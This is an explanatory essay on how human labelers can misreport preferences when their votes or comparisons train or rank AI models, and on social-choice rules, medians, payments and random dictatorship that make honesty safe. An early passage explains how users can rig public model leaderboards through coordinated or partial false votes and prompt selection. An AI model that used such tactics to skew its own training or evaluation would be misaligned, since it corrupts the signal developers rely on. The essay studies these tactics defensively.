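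Hao and Duan's own model concerns workers who want influence. A navigation company repeatedly fine-tunes a language model on drivers' reports about traffic. Each driver states a probability that one of two answers is right, and the company trains on a weighted average. Road sensors later show which answer was correct, and the company adjusts each driver's weight based on how accurate the report was. Hao and Duan prove that two common schemes, one that infers reliability from the reports and one that takes the median, never settle on the most accurate driver. Their shortfall, compared with relying on that driver from the start, grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Under Hao and Duan's reweighting scheme, drivers do best by being truthful, and the shortfall grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so 100 times as many rounds make it about 10 times as large. The scheme also outperformed the benchmarks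 in fine-tuning experiments on real-world datasets. However, it needs a fact to check the reports against, and there is none for a value judgment such as whether a model should help write a one-sided speech.

### Spotting false labels

Without such a fact, a developer can only look for suspicious patterns. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines this for public leaderboards, where users vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models and the votes determine a ranking. Users can often tell which model wrote an answer, so they can vote for a favourite regardless of quality. Someone whose votes always help the same model stands out, because sincere votes should sometimes count against it. But false votes are still difficult to detect if they are spread over a group of users, or if each user votes falsely only some of the time.

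Users can also influence the ranking without casting a false vote, by submitting many prompts that their favourite handles well. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by giving labelers a fixed list of comparisons, and the Borda theorem rules it out by assuming that pairs are drawn at random. Neither safeguard applies when a company collects comparisons from its users' ordinary conversations.

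Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a spread of scores for each output, which is wide where labelers disagree. They tested it on data that mixed two labeling goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version of the model, the outputs explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when it was trained on each goal separately. A developer can tell from a drop like this that labelers are judging by different standards, but not whether those standards are sincere.

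Filtering out erratic labelers can change the results and help a dishonest labeler. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out, as careless errors are usually assumed to do. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A labeler who sticks carefully to one false vector would pass a consistency filter more easily than an honest person who finds the questions hard, and would carry more weight in the remaining data.

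## What deterministic rules can and cannot prevent

Plurality voting, Borda counts and averages of preference vectors all reward misreporting, and no deterministic rule fully solves this problem when there are three or more options. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, as did the economist Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975. Their theorem assumes that people may hold any preferences. Some deterministic rules are strategyproof when preferences have a simpler structure, or when the developer can charge people for their influence.

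### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose every voter submits a ranking of the options, and a deterministic rule uses the rankings to pick a single winner. If at least three options can win under the rule, the rule is either manipulable (not strategyproof) or a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the same voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others report.

Under the theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule must either be a dictatorship or choose between at most two options. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator gets what they ask for and nobody else's ballot matters. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

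A proof by the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg is easiest to follow with two voters, Ann and Ben. Under any strategyproof rule, once Ann's ballot is fixed, the options that Ben can still make win form his menu. If Ben votes honestly, his favourite option on the menu must win. Otherwise he could make it win by submitting a different ballot, and the rule would not be strategyproof. The same holds for Ann's menu when Ben's ballot is fixed.

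Ann's first choice, $x$, is always on Ben's menu. Some pair of ballots makes $x$ win. If Ben submits his ballot from that pair, $x$ is on Ann's menu, so she gets it by voting honestly. Therefore, $x$ wins whenever both voters rank it first.

The rest of Ann's ranking has no effect on Ben's menu. Suppose it did, so that $z$ is on Ben's menu under one ranking that puts $x$ first but not under another. If Ben ranks $z$ first and $x$ second, he gets $z$ under Ann's first ranking and $x$ under her second. Ann would then gain by submitting the second ranking when the first is her true one.

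Now suppose Ben's menu contains $x$ and $y$ but not $z$. Ann ranks $x$, $z$, $y$, and Ben ranks $z$, $y$, $x$. Ben gets $y$, the best item on his menu. If Ann had copied Ben's ballot, both would have ranked $z$ first, and $z$, which she prefers to $y$, would have won. The rule is therefore manipulable, so a strategyproof rule must give Ben a menu with either $x$ alone or every possible winner.

Ann is the dictator if the menu her ranking leaves Ben always holds only her first choice, and Ben is the dictator if it always holds every option. The rule can't switch between these menus depending on Ann's ranking, because she would then sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Ann could force $x$ by ranking it first, but left Ben a free choice by ranking $y$ first. If her true ranking was $y$, $x$, $z$ and Ben was about to choose $z$, she would falsely rank $x$ first. These steps all need a third option,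 so the proof fails when only two can win. The proof extends to any number of voters by induction.

Plurality voting in the electorate of 100 people illustrates the theorem. A wins an honest vote with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25. If C's 25 supporters vote for B instead, B wins with 60, and all 25 are better off because they prefer B to A. One of them switching alone wouldn't change the winner, but under a strategyproof rule no voter can gain by misreporting, however the others vote. Once five of them have switched, A and B have 40 votes each. If ties go to A, the sixth person to switch makes B win.

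Choosing the Condorcet winner would give these 25 people what they want without any misreporting, but it would give A's supporters a reason to misreport. If 26 of the 40 falsely rank B last, C beats B by 51 to 49. B still beats A and A still beats C, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule needs a fallback. If the fallback is plurality, A wins.

### Scores and grades

Scores carry more information than rankings, but rules that use them are still open to strategic misreporting. A more general theorem in Gibbard's 1973 paper covers any procedure in which each person picks a message from a finite list and the messages together determine one outcome. A message could be a ranking, a set of marks out of ten or a list of approved options. If at least three outcomes are possible and no single person can force whichever outcome they want, then at least one person could have preferences for which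 no message is best regardless of what the others send.

Under approval voting, for example, each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. One of C's supporters ranks C first, B second and A last. If the close contest is between A and B, this voter should approve both B and C. If it is between B and C, approving B could make C lose. Neither ballot is a lie, because both are consistent with the voter's true ranking, but the voter still has to guess how everyone else will vote. Letting voters grade options on a finer scale doesn't remove the guesswork, because in a close contest between A and B, C's supporters do best by giving B the top grade, even if they feel lukewarm about it.

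For AI training, the theorem implies a large loss of welfare in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if $k$ labelers' preferences can take any form, a strategyproof RLHF method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Their proof gives every option its own feature, so that preference vectors can express any ranking and the voting theorem applies. Suppose the first of ten labelers is a dictator who values option $a$ at 1 and option $b$ at 0.99, while the other nine value $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 1. The dictator's choice, $a$, produces a total welfare of 1, while $b$ would have produced 9.99. A method that always chooses between the same two options can do even worse, because everyone may prefer a third.

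### The median on a single scale

Sometimes people's preferences are structured in a way that rules out the situations the theorem depends on. Suppose five people are deciding how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. If the result is the median, it is 5, and as with the office thermostat, nobody can move it closer to their ideal by misreporting. If the person at 8 reports 10, the result stays at 5, and if they report 4, it falls to 4.

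The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median on a single scale is strategyproof, and it is also group-strategyproof. People who want a higher result already report numbers above the median, and they can move the median only by reporting numbers below it, which lowers the result. A group with members on both sides can't move the median without making one side worse off.

With an even number of voters, there are two middle numbers, and choosing the point halfway between them lets people benefit from lying again. If one person wants 0 and another wants 1, the first can move the result from 0.5 to 0 by reporting −1. As *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* explains, Moulin's remedy was essentially to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report, which makes the total odd.

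The three behaviours in the electorate of 100 also fit on a line, from writing the one-sided speech as asked (A), through adding counterarguments (B), to declining (C). Nobody in that electorate ranks B last. If everyone names their favourite and the developer takes the median, B wins because both middle voters want it. A's supporters can't change the result to A by misreporting. But someone who dislikes being lectured most of all might rank A first, C second and B last. If one vote could tip the median from B to C, this person would gain by naming C as their favourite. The median protects against misreporting only if the developer knows that nobody has preferences like these.

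### Several features at once

Most preference vectors have several features, and their middle can be defined in more than one way. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's reports. It is where a point would come to rest if each voter pulled it towards their own report with the same force, regardless of distance. The obvious way to exaggerate, moving a report directly away from the geometric median, therefore leaves the median where it was. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) includes a proof of this.

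A voter can still gain by changing the direction of their pull. Suppose three people have their ideals at $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1.73)$ and $(1000, 0)$. Their three equal pulls cancel only where they are 120 degrees apart, so the geometric median is at about $(0.5, 0.87)$, 1 unit from the second person's ideal. If the second person reports $(0, 2.6)$ instead, the geometric median moves to about $(0.75, 1.30)$, which is 0.87 units from their true ideal. The example follows one in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, which credits the first proof of manipulability to Kim and Roush in 1984.

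The second person ends up closer to their ideal by a factor of about 1.15. The same paper proves that this factor can be arbitrarily large. The worst cases arise when other people's reports fall almost on one line, such as a left–right political divide. A strategic voter's best report is then closer to that line than their true ideal is. If everyone does this, the reports move even closer to the line and the incentive to misreport grows, until voters effectively ignore every feature except the most polarised one.

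Such large gains require the voter's ideal to be in a very particular place, so they are probably rare. The paper proves that when many voters' reports come independently from one smooth distribution, the possible gain has a limit that depends on the distribution. The geometric median also prevents any minority from moving the result wherever it likes.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each feature separately. It is strategyproof if each person wants every feature as close as possible to their own ideal, regardless of the other features. Someone who likes jokes only in short answers doesn't meet this condition, because their view on humour depends on length. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan proved that if preferences can link features in this way, even very slightly, any strategyproof rule that chooses an ideal everyone shares is a dictatorship.

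Even with separate features, people can gain by misreporting together. Suppose three people set three sliders for a model's humour, formality and detail, and each wants a different slider at 1 and the other two at 0. Each slider gets one report of 1 and two of 0, so the medians are all 0, at a distance of 1 from each person's ideal. If all three agree to report one third for every slider, each median becomes one third and everyone's distance falls to about 0.82. Nobody can then gain by breaking the agreement alone, because the other two reports keep each median at one third. The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof but not group-strategyproof, as Feffer and colleagues note.

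In Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, the coordinate-wise median also gives the majority every disputed case. More than half of the reports are identical, so the median for every feature is the majority's number. The geometric median has the same effect, since the minority's combined pull is too weak to move it off the majority's vector. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the coordinate-wise median might therefore be worse than averaging, even though it removes the incentive to lie. Under averaging, the majority wins every disputed case only when people misreport.

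### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the coordinate-wise median in a training method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the preference vector that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate a vector for each labeler from that person's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a range of vectors that the data can't rule out.
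3. Pick one vector from each labeler's range and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every combination gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by whichever of these medians rates it lowest.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 guards against behaviour that looks good only because the data contain little evidence about it.

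The method assumes the developer can train the model to set every feature independently, so the achievable combinations of features fill a box (a "hyperrectangle"). If humour and detail both run from −1 to 1, every pair of values in that range must be achievable. The best behaviour then turns a feature fully up if its weight is positive and fully down if its weight is negative, whatever the weight's size. With accurate estimates, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less". Each vote has only two possible outcomes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out strategyproofness.

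If features come bundled, labelers can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose the model can give only two answers, one with features $(1, 0)$ and one with $(0, 1)$, and three labelers have the vectors $(1, 0.5)$, $(0, 1.5)$ and $(3, 3)$. The coordinate-wise median is $(1, 1.5)$, which favours the second answer. The first labeler prefers the first answer and can get it by reporting $(2, 0.5)$, which changes the median to $(2, 1.5)$. Real features are often bundled. For example, a very short answer can't also be very detailed.

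When the assumption holds and labelers can report their vectors directly, the method is exactly strategyproof. When the developer has to estimate vectors from comparisons, it is only approximately so. Estimation errors can turn a small positive weight into a negative one, so a labeler with a mild preference may gain by answering as if it were strong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from lying is at most

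$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of comparisons per labeler and $c$ a constant. If each labeler answers four times as many comparisons, the limit on the gain falls by about half. More features raise it.

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours. If humour hardly varies in those comparisons, they provide little information about the labeler's view of humour, and $\kappa_i$ is large. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually need good data only about the best behaviour, but this one needs it about every behaviour, because a labeler who lies might steer the model towards any of them. Labelers can't raise $\kappa_i$ themselves, since the developer fixes the list of comparisons.

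The second guarantee limits lost welfare, the gap per labeler between the result and the utilitarian optimum:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second is the loss from estimating vectors from limited data, and it grows with the number of labelers. In this term, $\kappa^{*}$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. A developer who doubles the number of labelers has to ask each of them about four times as many questions to keep the second term from rising, which is a lot to expect of volunteers like the Moral Machine's. The guarantee also covers labelers who exaggerate the size of their weights, because a labeler whose report has the correct signs does no extra damage by making the weights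 larger.

The first term depends on a lemma that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their average. This is reasonable for a symmetric population but false for a lopsided one. If 70 labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.23, so the utilitarian optimum is to turn the feature up. The median is −0.1, so the method turns it down. The average labeler then gets −0.23 instead of 0.23, and adding more labelers in the same proportions doesn't reduce the loss. The low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant would be in the same position as those 30 labelers, because they have a great deal at stake but are outnumbered.

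### Charging people for their influence

A developer can also use money, instead of chance, to make honest reporting worthwhile. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company trains the model to maximise the groups' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, any group that places some value on every output, but not the same value on all of them, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite output.

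Under the payment scheme, each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. If $W_{-i}$ is the total benefit to everyone except group $i$, minus the training penalty, then group $i$ pays

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i) .$$

The first part of this charge doesn't depend on group $i$'s report. Apart from that fixed amount, the group receives its own benefit plus $W_{-i}$, which is the total the company is trying to maximise. The group therefore wants the company to maximise the true total, and an honest report lets the company do so.

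The earlier example, in which labeler 1 lies to get option $b$ instead of $a$, shows how the charge works if we ignore the training penalty. If both labelers are honest, labeler 2 would have got $a$ anyway, so labeler 1 pays nothing and keeps a benefit of 0.5. If labeler 1 lies, labeler 2 loses 0.5, and labeler 1 has to pay that amount out of a benefit of 0.75. This leaves labeler 1 with 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 from being honest.

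Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model, in one task that set harmlessness against humour and another that set the quality of summaries against their faithfulness. Without payments, groups gained by overstating their size or exaggerating their differences, but with payments, honesty gave the best result in every case reported. The experiment covered only these two kinds of misreport, and the company chose from a limited set of blended models. If errors distort the reported rewards by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward model.

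Calculating the charges exactly takes one additional training run per group, to find out how the model would have turned out without that group. Stopping those runs early takes less computation and still makes honest reporting each group's best strategy, but some charges may be negative, meaning the company has to pay the group. The scheme also doesn't work for methods like MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective isn't a sum of separate benefits.

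Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer a method without payments because they think payments are often impractical. Charging also conflicts with the reasons for consulting a representative public, because only people whose values change the outcome have to pay. In the two-labeler example, labeler 2 reports honestly but has to pay 0.25, because labeler 1 would have received $b$ if labeler 2 had not taken part.

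The scheme also assumes that a unit of benefit is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Suppose it is worth a dollar to labeler 1 but only 40 cents to labeler 2, who is poorer. Option $a$ is then worth 20 cents to labeler 2, who would have to pay 25 cents for it. Labeler 2 does better by pretending to be indifferent and letting labeler 1 have $b$. If the developer paid everyone a flat fee for taking part, labeler 2 would still be 5 cents better off hiding their preference, because the fee doesn't depend on what anyone reports.

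## Random dictatorship and why it makes honesty safe

A developer can make honest reporting safe without charging anyone by leaving the decision partly to chance. Even ordinary voting rules do this when they break a tie by drawing lots. If two people want different things, as Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, points out, no deterministic rule can pick a winner while treating both people and both options alike. *Random dictatorship*, or random ballot, uses chance every time:

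1. Everyone reports a first choice.
2. The developer draws one person, with the same chance for each.
3. The developer adopts that person's first choice and ignores all the other reports.

An option's chance of winning is therefore the share of people who rank it first. In the electorate of 100 people, A has a 40% chance, B has 35% and C has 25%. If people report preference vectors instead of single choices, the developer adopts the vector of the person drawn.

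### Why lying cannot help

Suppose Cara is one of C's 25 supporters. If the draw picks someone else, her ballot has no effect. If it picks her, she gets whatever she named. Her ballot matters only in that case, and the best thing she can have named is her true favourite. In symbols, if there are $n$ people, person $j$ names option $x_j$ and Cara's utility is $u$, her expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,u(x_{\text{Cara}}) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq \text{Cara}} u(x_j) .$$

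Only the first term depends on her report, and it is largest when she tells the truth, so she doesn't need to know how anyone else will vote.

If Cara names B instead, C's chance falls from 25% to 24% and B's rises from 35% to 36%. A stays at 40%. Say she values C at 1, B at 0.6 and A at 0. The lie then costs her 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. Under plurality, votes that moved from C to B could take the win away from A. Here they can only take probability away from C. The economist Richard Zeckhauser called this property *probabilistic linearity*, as Feffer and colleagues note: moving votes between two options changes only those two options' chances, in proportion to the number of votes moved. Even if all 25 of C's supporters named B, A would keep its 40%. (People from different camps can still sometimes gain by misreporting together.)

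Some rules that use chance can still reward misreporting. Suppose each option's chance were proportional to the square of its votes. Honest ballots would give A 46.4%, B 35.5% and C 18.1%. If Cara switched her vote from C to B, C would lose 1.5 percentage points and B would gain 1.8, with the extra 0.3 coming from A. Switching would still leave her worse off if she valued B at 0.6, but better off if she valued it at 0.9.

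### What strategyproofness means for a lottery

Strategyproofness needs a careful definition when the result is a lottery. Cara's ballot contains only a ranking, which doesn't settle which of two lotteries she prefers, because that depends on how much she likes each option. In his 1977 paper on voting with chance, Allan Gibbard therefore defined a rule as strategyproof if an honest ballot gives a voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, whatever the others report and whatever utilities fit the voter's ranking. The squares rule fails because a voter who likes B nearly as much as C would gain by lying.

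Brandt calls this a rather strong requirement, since utilities that hardly anyone has can make a rule fail it. Random dictatorship meets it easily. Compared with any lie, an honest ballot moves some probability to the voter's favourite from something they like less and changes nothing else, so a voter can see that honesty is better without knowing their own utilities.

### Gibbard's 1977 theorem

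Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of two simple kinds of rule, *unilateral* and *duple*, which *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) defines. A unilateral rule depends only on the ballot of one fixed person. A duple rule always chooses between the same two options, though it may use everyone's ballots to do so. In a mixture, the developer draws one of these rules at random, with probabilities fixed before anyone votes, and applies it.

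The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case without chance, in which the rule has to be a single unilateral or duple rule.

Random dictatorship in the electorate of 100 is a mixture of 100 unilateral rules, each with a probability of 1/100. Other mixtures are strategyproof too:

| Rule | Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | Draw a person and take their first choice | 40% | 35% | 25% |
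| Proportional Borda | Draw a person, then take their first choice two times in three and their second choice otherwise | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| Random pair | Draw two of the three options and hold a majority vote between them | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Proportional Borda gives each option a chance equal to its share of all Borda points. A's supporters could win an ordinary Borda count by ranking B last, but under the proportional version, each supporter who does this only moves a third of a percentage point of probability from B to C, which they like even less. The random pair rule is strategyproof because ballots don't affect which pair comes up, and within a pair nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, credits Salvador Barberà with the general result that every strategyproof rule that treats all people alike and all options alike is a mixture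 of two basic types, which resemble Borda's and Condorcet's methods with chance added.

The converse of the theorem is false. For example, a rule that always chose the option Ann ranked last would be unilateral, but it would give Ann a reason to lie.

### Why efficiency leaves only random dictatorship

In this electorate, proportional Borda and the random pair both choose B, the Condorcet winner, more often than random dictatorship does. But they can also choose an option even when everyone prefers another. Suppose all 100 people rank A first, B second and C third. Proportional Borda still chooses B a third of the time, and so does the random pair, because its draw leaves A out that often.

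A rule is *Pareto efficient* if it never chooses an option when everyone prefers some other option. Among strategyproof rules with at least three options, only mixtures of dictatorships are Pareto efficient. This follows from Gibbard's theorem. Every rule in the mixture must be efficient, because the developer will sometimes draw it. No duple rule is efficient, since everyone might rank a third option first. A unilateral rule is efficient only if it always chooses its one voter's favourite. If it chose something else, it would still do so when everyone else submitted the same ballot as that voter, and then everyone would prefer the favourite. Only dictatorships remain, and if the rule treats all people alike, each person must have the same chance of being the dictator.

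Brandt attributes this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein and considers it much better news than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because giving everyone an equal chance of being the dictator is fairer than having a fixed one. Economists widely use the rule in problems such as assigning objects to people.

According to Wolitzky, Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg derived random dictatorship in 1986 without assuming strategyproofness. They required Pareto efficiency, a version of Kenneth Arrow's condition that irrelevant options shouldn't matter, and a condition that adding options can never raise an existing option's chance of being chosen. Together with a mild technical condition, these requirements leave only random dictatorship, possibly with unequal weights. If a developer used random dictatorship, nobody could make a favoured behaviour more likely by adding decoys to the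 list.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The uniqueness result holds only when there are at least three options, voters are free to hold any ranking, and there are no payments. Honesty can be safe without a lottery when one of these conditions is missing, as in a majority vote between two options, a rule that picks the median position on a single scale, or a system that charges voters for influence.

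Gibbard requires honesty to be best against every combination of ballots the others might cast, however unlikely. A labeler among thousands doesn't know those ballots and might treat them as independent draws from one population. A weaker requirement would be that honesty is best on average for every belief of this kind. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports a 2011 proof by Andrew McLennan that, even under this weaker requirement, random dictatorship is the only efficient rule that treats all people alike when there are at least three options.

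*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* relaxes efficiency as well, requiring roughly that an option everyone ranks first win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For a given number of options, each option's chance of winning must then stay within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of its share of first choices. The proof shows that an option's chance depends almost entirely on how many people rank it first, and that each additional first choice adds nearly the same amount. Since the chance must rise from about 0 when nobody ranks the option first to about 1 when everybody does, each of the $n$ voters must add about $1/n$. A developer who accepts a small risk of passing over an option everyone ranks first is therefore still left with something close to random dictatorship.

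### When people are indifferent

Random dictatorship as described so far needs everyone to have a single favourite. Suppose Ann likes A and B equally and C less. Ben ranks them B, A, C, and Cara ranks them C, B, A. If the draw picks Ann, the developer could toss a coin between A and B. But A would then win one time in six, even though B is better for Ben and Cara and no worse for Ann. Brandt notes that simple tie-breaking like this typically makes the rule inefficient.

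The usual remedy is *random serial dictatorship*. The developer puts everyone in a random order. The first person narrows the options to their favourites, the next person narrows what is left, and so on. If Ann comes first, she leaves A and B, and whoever comes next chooses B. Overall, B wins with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Honesty remains safe because a person's report can't change which options earlier people leave, and a truthful report keeps that person's favourites among them. Similarly, a labeler with no opinion on humour could leave that feature to the next person in the order.

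Running this procedure is easy, but Brandt reports that calculating the exact probability of each option is computationally intractable. A developer who wanted to publish the odds for a large group would have to estimate them, for example by simulating the draw many times.

### Giving people a positive reason to be honest

Strategyproofness only requires that lying never helps. An honest ballot may not help either. Under plurality, most single votes change nothing, so someone who finds the questions tedious has little reason to answer them carefully. Wolitzky therefore sets a stricter standard, under which honest votes must bring a positive gain. He calls a rule *fully sincere* if it meets two conditions:

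- A voter gains by voting for an option whenever they prefer it to the lottery they would face without that vote, and only then.
- A voter always does better by voting for an option they like more than for one they like less.

No deterministic rule is fully sincere, because too many votes leave the result unchanged. Some lotteries aren't fully sincere either. The squares rule, for example, breaks the second condition because Cara's vote can help B more than C.

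Wolitzky also gives an example that breaks the first condition. Half the time the rule picks an option with probability equal to its vote share, and half the time it picks one of three options with equal chances. After a single vote, for A, the chances are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A second voter values A at 6, B at 5 and C at 0, and so prefers B to the current lottery, which is worth about 4.83 to this voter. But a vote for B changes the chances to 5/12 for A, 5/12 for B and 1/6 for C. This lowers the lottery's value to about 4.58, because all of B's extra probability comes from A, the voter's favourite.

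Wolitzky's main theorem covers rules that depend only on how many votes each option receives. The fully sincere rules mix vote shares with a fixed lottery that ignores the votes, and the lottery's weight must shrink as votes come in. The lottery works like a set of phantom votes counted along with the real ones. In the example, one phantom vote split equally among the three options would also give starting chances of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A vote for B would then change them to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, which is worth about 4.89 to the voter, so voting for B now benefits them.

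The rule that responds most to voters has no phantom votes, and each option's chance is its share of the votes. If everyone has one vote, this is random dictatorship. In a large group, however, the positive incentive to be honest is tiny. With the Moral Machine's 1.3 million participants, one vote would shift an option's chance by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, which is unlikely to outweigh the effort of thinking hard about a question.

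Wolitzky's standard also allows people to vote for several options. Under *random approval voting*, each person approves as many options as they like, and an option's chance of winning is its share of all approvals. Suppose all 100 voters have approved only their favourite. The lottery is then worth 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.46 to Cara, less than B's 0.6, so she gains by approving B too. If all 25 of C's supporters do the same, the chances become 32% for A, 48% for B and 20% for C. But if B were worth only 0.3 to Cara, the original lottery would be worth 0.355, and approving B would hurt her.

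Cara can express more under this rule than under random dictatorship, but she needs some idea of how the others will vote to decide where to stop approving options. Wolitzky shows that voters generally have no ballot that is best whatever the others do. He does show that in any pure equilibrium, each voter has a reason to approve the options they like best and not to skip a better one for a worse one. Random dictatorship is easier to use well for people who know nothing about each other's views.

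### Proposals to use chance for AI values

Mahendra Prasad's 2018 chapter, *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem*, applied voting theory to AI values, but its framework is built around ordinary approval voting, and its abstract mentions no rule that uses chance. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, credits the chapter with a "brief discussion of tactical voting". In *Rational group decision-making*, a talk based partly on the chapter, Prasad (2019) calls the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem probably the most important in social science. He recommends approval voting, mainly because it avoids cyclic majorities. Following the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician, he looks largely to institutions to encourage honesty, and gives contract law as an example. A developer could use such institutions and also design a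 voting rule that makes it in people's interest to be honest.

Baum argues that misreporting is only one way to manipulate an AI system's values. Someone could also ask loaded questions or decide whose values count. Random dictatorship prevents neither. Whoever decides which people are in the draw also decides how likely each set of values is to be chosen.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends using chance more directly. It proposes maximal lotteries as an alternative to RLHF and argues that they are particularly well suited to alignment. Maximal lotteries are based on head-to-head majorities, so they would choose B every time in the electorate of 100. Since they are Pareto efficient and aren't random dictatorships, Gibbard's theorem implies that they can't be strategyproof in his sense.

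Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the averaging of preference vectors with random dictatorship. In their two-group model, the draw has a 30% chance of picking a member of a 30% minority, and that person's vector then decides every case. On average, the minority wins 30% of disputed cases, however far apart the groups are. Averaging gave it a smaller share even when everyone was honest. Random dictatorship also stops the majority from gaining by misreporting. Under averaging, the majority won every disputed case by shifting its reports by 25 degrees. A majority member who made the same shift under random dictatorship and won the draw would get a system that gave the wrong answer, by their own standards, in 14% of all dilemmas.

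Feffer and colleagues write that the rule solves all the problems they found with averaging, but they do not endorse it. They cite earlier writers who thought it left too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions, and they suggest that AI systems may also need channels for debate and reconciliation between groups. The 30% figure is also an average over possible draws. If a carmaker drew one person and used that person's vector in every car permanently, the minority would win either all the disputed cases or none of them. If the carmaker drew again for each dilemma, the minority would win about 300 of every 1,000 disputed cases.

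## Building the lottery into a trained model

A developer can implement random dictatorship in at least three ways. One is to draw a single person at random, train a model on that person's preferences and use it for everything. Another is to train a small add-on to the model for each participant and answer each query with a randomly drawn add-on. The third is to skip the draw and rely on the randomness already present in how language models generate text. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, all three give everyone the same expected welfare. They also show that ordinary RLHF can produce something close to a random dictatorship without anyone intending it.

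### The impact of a model

In this framework, everything a model does is a choice between two answers. For a query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the first answer's features minus the second's. A person with preference vector $\theta_n$ then likes the first answer better by $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$. The model has its own vector $\theta$ and gives the first answer with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = e^x/(1+e^x)$. The *impact* of the model is

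$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over the queries the model will meet in use. Impact measures how much more of each feature people get from this model than from one that picks its answers by tossing a coin. A person's welfare is those amounts weighted by how much the person cares about each feature, or $\theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$.

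Suppose half of all queries offer a choice between a plain answer and a humorous one, and the other half between a short answer and a detailed one. The two answers always differ by one unit of humour or detail. A model that always picks humour and detail has an impact of (0.25, 0.25), because each trait varies in half the queries, and in those the model delivers one unit where a coin flip would deliver half a unit on average. Ann has the vector (3, 1), so this model is ideal for her and gives her a welfare of 1. Ben has the vector (−1, 2), so his ideal model picks plain, detailed answers and has an impact of (−0.25, 0.25). It gives him a welfare of 0.75 and Ann a welfare of −0.5.

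### One draw or many

If the developer tosses a coin once and adopts either Ann's ideal model or Ben's, Ann's expected welfare is half of 1 plus half of −0.5, or 0.25. If the developer tosses a coin for every query, humour appears half the time and detail always, so the impact is (0, 0.25), which also gives Ann 0.25. The two figures match because welfare is linear in impact, so averaging Ann's welfare over the possible models gives the same result as averaging the models' impacts and then calculating her welfare. Strategyproofness also depends only on expected welfare, so if one method is strategyproof, the other is too.

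Only the spread of results differs, as it did for the carmaker. A single draw leaves Ann with either 1 or −0.5 permanently, while thousands of draws give her an average close to 0.25. This is a good reason to draw for each query, but the calculation assumes that welfare adds up over queries. It omits the loss to someone who minds that a model grants a request in the morning and refuses the same request in the afternoon.

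The developer only has to fix the chances before any reports come in. The chances don't have to be equal, and participants don't have to know them.

### Voting query by query

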